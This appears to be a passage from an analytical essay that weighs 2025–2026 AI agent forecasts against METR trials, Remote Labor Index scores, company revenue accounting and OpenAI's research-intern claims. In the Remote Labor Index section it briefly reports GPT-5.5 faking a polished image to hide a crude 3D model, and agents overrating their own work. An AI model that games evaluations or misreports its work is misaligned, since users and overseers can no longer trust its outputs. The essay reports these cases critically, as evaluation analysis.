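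Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so the whole list takes 73 hours instead of 100, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also put people off. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. METR thinks the trial probably understates the true speedup. It also thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

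The refusals may be more useful than the estimates for judging Altman's forecast. By late 2025, some experienced programmers refused to give up AI on half their tasks, even for $50 an hour. This is good evidence that AI tools had become part of their work, but weaker evidence that their output had changed, because the developers in the first trial had also thought AI was helping.

### How much faster people feel

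Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and it published the results in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how it worded the question.

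METR expected gains in speed to differ from gains in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. The work is much faster, but the gain in value is small if the researcher would never have spent a week on a dashboard. Claims about speed therefore tend to exaggerate how much a company benefits. METR recommends that AI developers ask their staff about value, which it considers an improvement on existing surveys such as Anthropic's.

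Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. The returning developers in METR's second trial took 18% less, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the survey covered different people, a later period and tasks they had chosen with AI in mind. But respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been otherwise, and METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown during those months.

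Part of this difference may come from who answered. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported a gain of ten times or more in at least two answers. It could see published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or may have overcorrected for it.

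METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that asked people how fast they worked and also timed them, so nobody knows whether the 40-point gap between felt and measured speed has since grown or shrunk. A company that relies on its employees' impressions still has a poor basis for saying that agents changed its output.

### The Remote Labor Index

The trials measured people working with AI, not whether an agent could take over a project, which was Newport's question. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published in October, introduced a benchmark designed to test that. The researchers, who worked mainly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects included animation, architecture, product design, audio production,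 data analysis and games. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive had cost more than $10,000.

An agent receives the client's brief and the files that the freelancer had. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried using detailed checklists but found that an agent's design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

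When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched, the best agent, from the company Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The index lists poor quality (45.6% of cases) and incomplete work (35.7%) as the most common reasons for failure. For example, some videos stopped early, and some houses changed shape between views. The agents did best at audio, images such as logos, report writing and finding data.

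| Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 1.25% | 3 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

ChatGPT agent's 1.25% result is much better evidence for Newport's verdict than his anecdote about the drop-down menu. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of Cherny's code in December 2025, yet it matched the professionals on fewer than 4% of these projects. An agent could therefore write most of an expert programmer's code and still be almost useless as a replacement for a freelance animator.

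The benchmark's design makes this contrast somewhat sharper. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, the part of a website or app that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser, but agents were already good at that kind of work. Scoring is also all or nothing, so an agent that does 90% of a project well gets no credit, even if a freelancer could finish the rest in an hour. On the other hand, the researchers excluded work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job.

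Scores rose quickly in 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the same test. With 240 projects, chance could shift the score by about five points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise from 2.5%.

But the test conditions had changed along with the models. At launch each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized each draft until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the results. Measuring how much of the rise came from better models would require running an older one,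 such as Opus 4.5, under the July conditions.

The Center for AI Safety also wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled in under eight months". That is right if the baseline is Opus 4.5's 3.75%. The score rose more than sixfold from the 2.5% at launch, and a little less than fourfold from the score of Opus 4.6, the previous leader.

Human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.25% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice this. Agents also tended to overrate their own work, as the developers in METR's first trial had overrated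 their speed.

These results support Newport on what agents could do in 2025, but not all the predictions in his article. He quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought that agents built on language models would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised. A rise from 6 projects to 38 in about nine months doesn't refute that, since 202 projects remain, but it makes "never" a risky forecast. Fable 5's work was still often not good enough to sell. The Center for AI Safety showed three examples, including a design for an engagement ring, and thought no client would accept any of them as finished.

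### Did companies' output change?

The last part of Altman's forecast was about what companies produce, which a benchmark can't settle. Some evidence comes from a survey of executives in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that 78% of the firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker over the past three years. For a worker who produced $100,000 worth of goods a year, that would come to about $200 more after one year and $600 more after three.

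Few people would call such a change material, but an average can hide large differences. If all firms were the same size and 1% of them had gained 20 points while the rest gained nothing, the average would also be 0.2 points, and Altman would have been right about that 1%. The executives were also estimating the effect of all AI, not just agents, and their impressions may be no more accurate than those of METR's developers. Orrell also reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. This is consistent with gains concentrated in technology, but those seven companies also sell AI and the equipment for it, so their revenue could rise even if their own staff didn't use agents.

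The evidence therefore doesn't establish that agents materially changed any particular company's output in 2025. They may well have done so at a few software companies, but the available figures suggest that they didn't at companies in general.

### Altman's explanations in 2026

By July 2026 Altman had posted that OpenAI "did not have our best last 12 months ever" and that this was "mostly my fault", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman takes responsibility for OpenAI struggles* (2026). In a podcast interview published on 28 July, he blamed a lack of focus. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said that OpenAI's biggest worry in early 2025 had been whether its revenue would grow fast enough to justify all the computing power it was buying, so it had started consumer and media products as a hedge.

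Altman wasn't talking about the forecast, but "Reflections" dates from the same period. OpenAI would have had less reason to worry about demand if it had been sure that agents would transform businesses that year. This suggests that Altman's "may" reflected doubt, and that news reports that changed it to "will" made him sound more certain than his company was.

In another interview, released on 26 July, Altman divided AI products into three stages: chatbots, coding agents, and agents that work continuously over long periods, such as AI employees and colleagues. He described the third stage as still arriving (茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*). If AI colleagues were still to come in mid-2026, they can't have joined the workforce in 2025 in the sense Newport meant.

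Altman's best-known reassessment came in August, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. "I was wrong about a few things," he said, including speed, because "the economy just has so much inertia" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). He was referring to his expectation in 2023, when GPT-4 came out, that new companies would soon overturn the software business. He didn't mention "Reflections". But in the fuller account in 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he also admitted more generally that everyone's timelines had been too aggressive, and that people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

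He gave himself as an example, saying that even with Codex he still clicked through his email, copied text between chat programs and worked through to-do lists, much as he had for twenty years. He mainly blamed the product. He compared AI in 2026 to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had yet combined it in a form that changed people's habits.

### Does slow adoption rescue the forecast?

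The Remote Labor Index gave agents projects to complete, and the best agent at the benchmark's launch completed 2.5% of them. A defender of the forecast could argue that agents were ready in 2025 and companies were slow to use them, but slow adoption doesn't explain this result, because no manager had to approve a purchase and no employee had to change a habit. For most of the work in that benchmark, the main obstacle in 2025 was that agents couldn't do it well enough.

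Programming doesn't fit the explanation either, because programmers adopted agents quickly. It was the one occupation where agents were good enough, and programmers soon got used to working with them. METR had trouble finding people who would still work without AI.

Inertia explains slow adoption better in 2026 than in 2025. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees' work. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact nevertheless seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. With models this capable, a company that still does all its work without AI may be losing out through habit. But getting two-thirds of a job right can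 still leave someone with a lot of work, so slow adoption may partly be good judgment even in 2026.

Even if tests showed that the agents were good enough to join the workforce, slow adoption would explain why Altman's forecast failed rather than show that it was correct. He forecast that agents might join the workforce and change what companies produce, which depends on companies adopting them as well as on what the agents can do.

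Altman could have anticipated this inertia. By January 2025, almost two years after GPT-4, he had not seen the upheaval he had expected in the software business, and a month after "Reflections" he wrote that most people's lives would change little that year. If he had limited the forecast to programming, he would have had a good case by December that agents had joined the workforce, though he would still have needed a company's figures to show that its output had changed.

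## Revenue and usage figures as evidence of progress

Revenue shows that customers were willing to pay, which is better evidence of usefulness than an employee's impression of working faster. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) that revenue is his favorite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. But a company can describe the same sales with very different numbers, and sales can grow for reasons unrelated to better models.

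### OpenAI's $70 billion, $50 billion and $10 billion

Three figures for OpenAI's revenue reported in late 2026 can all be accurate, even though they differ. In September, news outlets reported that the company's annualized revenue was about $70 billion, and in October they reported about $50 billion. In November, OpenAI told investors that it had taken in $10 billion from July to September.

Annualized revenue, or "run rate", is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled to a full year. A company that earns $1 billion in September has an annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it earned almost nothing before then. The figure matches a real year's revenue only if sales stay level or if rises and falls in sales happen to cancel out.

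The other difference is how a company counts sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. The AI company can record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense (gross counting) or $80 of revenue (net counting), and it has $80 left in both cases.

Whether a company counts partner sales gross or net depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller and counts gross, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which method applies.

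The table shows how much the results can differ for an imaginary company. Its customers pay $100 million in July, $120 million in August and $140 million in September. Half of the sales go through a cloud provider, which keeps 20% of the money from those sales.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue for the quarter | $360 million | $324 million |
| The quarter multiplied by 4 | $1,440 million | $1,296 million |
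| September multiplied by 12 | $1,680 million | $1,512 million |

OpenAI's $70 billion figure was annualized gross revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that it came from information OpenAI had given investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. The $50 billion figure was annualized using OpenAI's usual method, and the $10 billion figure was actual revenue.

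The lower figure reflected a change of counting method, which doesn't mean that customers bought less, though some people took it as bad news about demand. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as fueling talk of a bubble. The more serious problem was that the $70 billion figure circulated without an explanation of how it was calculated. In early September OpenAI had said it was on track to exceed $40 billion, so anyone who compared the two figures would have seen growth of 75% within weeks, when growth by OpenAI's usual method was about 25%.

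Outsiders also can't easily check whether partner sales explain the whole $20 billion. If they do, partners' share was 29% of what OpenAI's customers paid. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6–10%. The two companies may have very different contracts, but an outsider would need a breakdown of OpenAI's sales to know.

The $50 billion figure also depends heavily on one month. If it is September's revenue multiplied by twelve, OpenAI earned about $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion that month and an average of only $2.9 billion in July and August. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four would give $40 billion. Even the $10 billion figure came from an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

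### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, amended it in November, and raised $81.3 billion that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Until then, Anthropic had announced its run rate in press releases but filed no accounts of its own, as capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, pointed out. In May the run rate was $47 billion, but the public knew the formula behind it only from an unnamed source quoted by Reuters Breakingviews, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of fees from customers who pay by usage and multiplies them by 13. It then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12:

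$$\text{run rate} = 13 \times \text{usage fees over 28 days} + 12 \times \text{monthly subscription fees}$$

For example, $5 billion in usage fees and $1 billion in subscriptions would give a run rate of $77 billion, so one busy month of usage can raise the figure quickly.

The amended prospectus uses the same method to give a run rate of about $81 billion for the end of October, and it includes a list of warnings. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reports that the figure is not a forecast, can vary with holidays, and may include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure.

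Anthropic's third-quarter revenue under standard US accounting rules was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. This figure is firmer than the run rate, but it too is unaudited, as are all the interim accounts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). US rules require an independent audit of the full-year accounts in a prospectus but not of the quarters since, so the auditors had not signed off on the months in which Anthropic grew most.

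The prospectus also reports profit in more than one way, so readers need to check which figure is being quoted. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules and an "adjusted" operating income of $2.463 billion under its own definition.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a December 2025 interview that it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. The companies' accounts show that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. Anthropic stays ahead even after adjusting for the accounting difference. Lowering its figure by 10% leaves $15.3 billion, and raising OpenAI's in the proportion of 50 to 70 gives $14 billion.

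OpenAI's public statements have no such document to support them yet. In early November its president said that businesses now provided most of its revenue. Figures from the investor call days later showed that business and consumer revenue were each about half of the total, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Both can be right if the business share is 51%, but "most" suggests a larger share.

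### Liability, vague praise and "AI washing"

The threat of lawsuits gives Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) its credibility. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for a prospectus, and the cover warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of this one.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for honest mistakes and unaudited figures. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Auditors are liable only for the parts they certified.

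A remark on stage or in a post carries less risk because investors who sue over it generally have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply. Such warnings aren't neutral forecasts, because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue when things go wrong. It therefore has a reason to list dangers that its chief executive would leave out of an interview.

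Courts dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Altman's "astonishing" would very likely count as puffery. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a line from Anthropic's prospectus that would very likely count too: "For the first time in history, intelligence is something humans can build". Opinions have some protection, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

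In the same prospectus, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5 lowered customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. This claim could be false, because it has a baseline and a number that Anthropic's billing records could support or refute, though a reader would still want to know which customers and tasks it covers. The legal test is therefore close to the first criterion for judging any retrospective claim, whether it is precise enough to be false, but the test also gives companies a reason to stay vague.

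The SEC has brought cases over false claims about AI, which it calls "AI washing". In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had falsely advertised using AI to choose investments based on clients' personal data. The SEC found that Delphia had never built this capability. Delphia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $42 million from investors and told them that Nate's AI completed purchases by itself. The SEC alleged that contract workers overseas completed the purchases by hand. Federal prosecutors, who brought criminal charges, put the true automation rate at effectively zero. Nate was a private company, so the case shows that the fraud rules cover what a start-up tells investors before it files a prospectus.

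Both cases were about whether a product existed, so they are little help in judging a claim that a real model is twice as good as last year's. A dispute over that claim would be about the choice of test.

### Why sales and technical progress can diverge

Better models attract customers. OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter came partly from demand for its newer models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But progress can also reduce revenue. A customer who moves the same work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 pays about 40% less, so Anthropic would need that customer to run about 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue.

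A company can also grow by charging low prices. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. In the same quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Much of that spending is on research and future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells each answer below cost. But customers would probably buy less if prices had to cover all of the company's spending.

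Bundling can also raise revenue from products that include AI, even when customers don't use the AI. In January 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its consumer Office subscriptions and raised the US price by $3 a month. Subscribers who paid the increase added to that revenue even if they never opened Copilot.

Sales also depend on how much computing power a company has. A company that runs short has to limit use or turn customers away, and its sales can jump once more chips arrive, even if the model hasn't changed. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

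A company can also increase its revenue by selling or buying advertising, whether or not its models improve. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August its advertising business had reached an annualized $1 billion. Anthropic mocked the decision in Super Bowl commercials, which may have won it customers.

### What user and token counts measure

A weekly user count is the number of people, or often accounts, that used a product at least once in seven days. Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Like AlphaFold's user count, the figure shows reach. According to 金融界, OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. The number of paying users is better evidence that people value the product, but it doesn't show how much each person pays or how much they use the product.

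Token counts cover everything a company's models read and write. Google announced 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and 980 trillion in July. This increase doesn't mean its models became twice as good in two months, because the count also rises when models reason at greater length, when agents reread the same files, or when a company adds AI summaries to a product people already use. An improvement can also lower the count, as when a new model solves the same problem in fewer steps.

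### Did revenue growth show that progress was accelerating?

To make an argument about pace, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. If revenue is the measure, these rising growth rates would meet the definition of acceleration.

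Todd thought it was "too early to tell" and identified the main weakness himself. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic came to make up more of the total. For example, one company might earn $90 million and grow 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stayed the same.

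He therefore proposed testing whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate once it had caught up with OpenAI and could no longer grow by taking market share. The third-quarter results are the first evidence on this question.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth | If repeated for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |
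| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | 49% | 5.0-fold |
| Both | $18.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% | 4.8-fold |

The two companies grew at almost the same rate, and their combined rate was close to the 4.7-fold growth of 2025 and far below the 8-fold rate of early 2026. Adding Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue isn't strictly correct, but it has little effect on growth rates if partners' shares stayed similar. The total had grown five- to sixfold since the third quarter of 2025. That is somewhat faster than in 2025, but Anthropic's larger share could account for the difference.

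Anthropic's own revenue growth slowed in both dollars and percentages. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion (144%) from the first quarter to the second and by $5.4 billion (47%) from the second to the third. Ehsan calculates that the company's run rate then rose about 14% in October. Three months at that pace would compound to 48%, well below the second quarter's 144%.

OpenAI, by contrast, grew faster than its earlier rate of three- to fourfold a year. One quarter can't establish a trend for either company, and summer may be a weak season. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions claims that usage drops in the third quarter, and he expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again. His other explanations for Anthropic's slower growth are that users disliked several of its models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

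Anthropic's revenue growth fell back to its 2025 rate in the same quarter that Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier. If Mowshowitz is right about Astra, growth slowed partly because a rival's technology had improved.

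## OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It had named this goal and a deadline in advance, but it used its own definition and data to judge whether it had met them. There are no shared rules for measuring how much research an AI system can do, as there are for reporting revenue. Having set a deadline does little to help outsiders evaluate OpenAI's claim if they don't know what counts as meeting it.

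### The goal and its definition

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman and Pachocki set two goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pachocki said the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* describes the 2026 goal as an "intern-level research assistant". These descriptions don't specify which tasks the system had to do, how often it had to succeed or who would judge the results.

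In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described the planned intern as autonomous and able to tackle specific research problems "end-to-end". AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) added that it would make small scientific discoveries. S5 Labs and AI Productivity are small websites, and the wording may be theirs rather than OpenAI's.

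In *Research acceleration* (2026), the 6 September post that declared the goal met, OpenAI defined an intern as any system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. It said some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is much less than S5 Labs had led its readers to expect, but it's a fair reading of "intern-level research assistant", since human interns also work under direction. However, the word "can" doesn't specify a success rate, so the definition covers a system that finishes one three-day task in fifty as well as one that finishes forty-nine.

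Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had handled every step itself, from choosing the goal to announcing the result. The same could happen in 2028. In the livestream, Altman said OpenAI wanted to build an automated AI researcher and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. TechCrunch quotes a description from that time of a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a researcher that works "under human supervision". There may be good safety reasons for the change, but it also makes the goal easier to reach. OpenAI could make clear what counts as success by publishing the test well before the 2028 deadline.

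### The evidence in September

Most of the evidence in the September post is about how much OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, the median member of the research organization was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this second figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a task a person would do in one still adds a full workday to the total.

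OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but conceded that its computing power had grown significantly too. Changes in how staff got technical help may be more informative. They were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. As far as OpenAI knew, the questions hadn't moved to another channel run by humans. Staff were probably asking agents instead, though this is evidence about troubleshooting more than about research.

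The most direct evidence was how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. The text gives no success rate for tasks of a few days, the length in OpenAI's definition.

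The charts also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI system also did the judging, and AI judges can differ widely from people. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave one model almost three times the score that people did.

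OpenAI acknowledged much of this, calling its measurements preliminary and writing that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with them. The company also had more than one interest in the result. Evidence of fast research helps to sell coding agents, but on the same day Pachocki published a warning about the dangers of acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

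The definition's "well-defined" also excludes much of what researchers do. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that leading agents performed poorly on open-ended research. OpenAI's own data are consistent with this, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

The September claim is believable if it means that agents can do some multi-day tasks with people helping along the way. The post doesn't show how reliably they do so.

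### The success rates in the November post

OpenAI published more precise figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). These are estimates of how often agents succeed without human intervention, and the tasks were again ones that OpenAI's staff had delegated to agents rather than a fixed test set. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method, so these rates shouldn't be compared with the September charts.

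| Type of task | Period | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August–18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 1 August–18 October | 25% |

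The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) states that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but this figure covers all tasks that agents did not finish unaided, and they may have finished some of them after a person stepped in. If half of all successes needed help, as with the longer tasks in the September post, agents would finish about 50% of the inference coding tasks, including those finished with help.

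OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff about agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team of ten without agents gets as much done as a team of six with them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. However, the survey relies on self-reports about a hypothetical trade, and METR's first trial showed how far experienced developers can misjudge how AI affects their work.

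In interviews, staff criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and staff credited those to people, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If their recollections are accurate, Codex did more than carry out well-defined tasks.

### What could raise the rates without better models

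OpenAI itself warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose staff give agents only two kinds of task, and the agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind.

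There is some reason to suspect a shift like this, because in September OpenAI listed monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, because a two-hour monitoring task may be much easier for an agent than a two-hour programming task.

But OpenAI also reported that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the tasks within each range also became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. One remedy would be to calculate the success rate for each kind of work in March and October, then average each month's rates, weighted by the March mix of tasks. Any remaining rise couldn't come from a shift between those kinds of work, though staff could still have chosen easier tasks of each kind.

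Other changes could raise the rates too. Staff may have learned to write clearer instructions, and they may have let agents spend more on each attempt. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, though OpenAI says shifts to more expensive models could be part of the reason. The count of interventions also depends on how people work. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, which leaves less time to correct each one. Some tasks that a person would once have helped with may therefore count as unaided successes, and others as failures.

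Clearer instructions and changing habits probably don't explain the whole increase. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, and outside tests also found large improvements in OpenAI's models during 2026. But these figures don't show how much of the doubling for shorter tasks came from better models.

### How much time a 46% success rate saves

A success rate also says little about usefulness until it is combined with the cost of checking. Suppose a task would take a researcher *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average saving is

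$$\text{hours saved} = pT - c$$

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate and half an hour of checking, this gives a saving of 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.88, or about 0.9 hours. The table shows how the saving depends on the checking time.

| Time spent checking | Saving at 23% (March) | Saving at 46% (October) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
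| 1 hour | −0.3 hours | 0.4 hours |
| 2 hours | −1.3 hours | −0.6 hours |

At a 46% success rate, delegation stops saving time once checking takes about 1 hour and 23 minutes. With half an hour of checking, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. A modest improvement in a model can therefore save its users much more time, provided they can check its work quickly. It is much harder to check quickly whether an experiment supports a conclusion than whether a program runs.

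The calculation leaves out the time it takes to write instructions and the price of running the agent. It also assumes that the researcher catches every failure. A missed error could waste far more than three hours if colleagues build on it. But a failed attempt may contain useful work, and researchers can avoid delegating tasks that are slow to check.

### How far the figures fall short of forecasts

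In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the November data to argue that influential forecasts exaggerate what agents can do. Naam compared estimates of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of early September. This is 133 times Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out at about 12 minutes.

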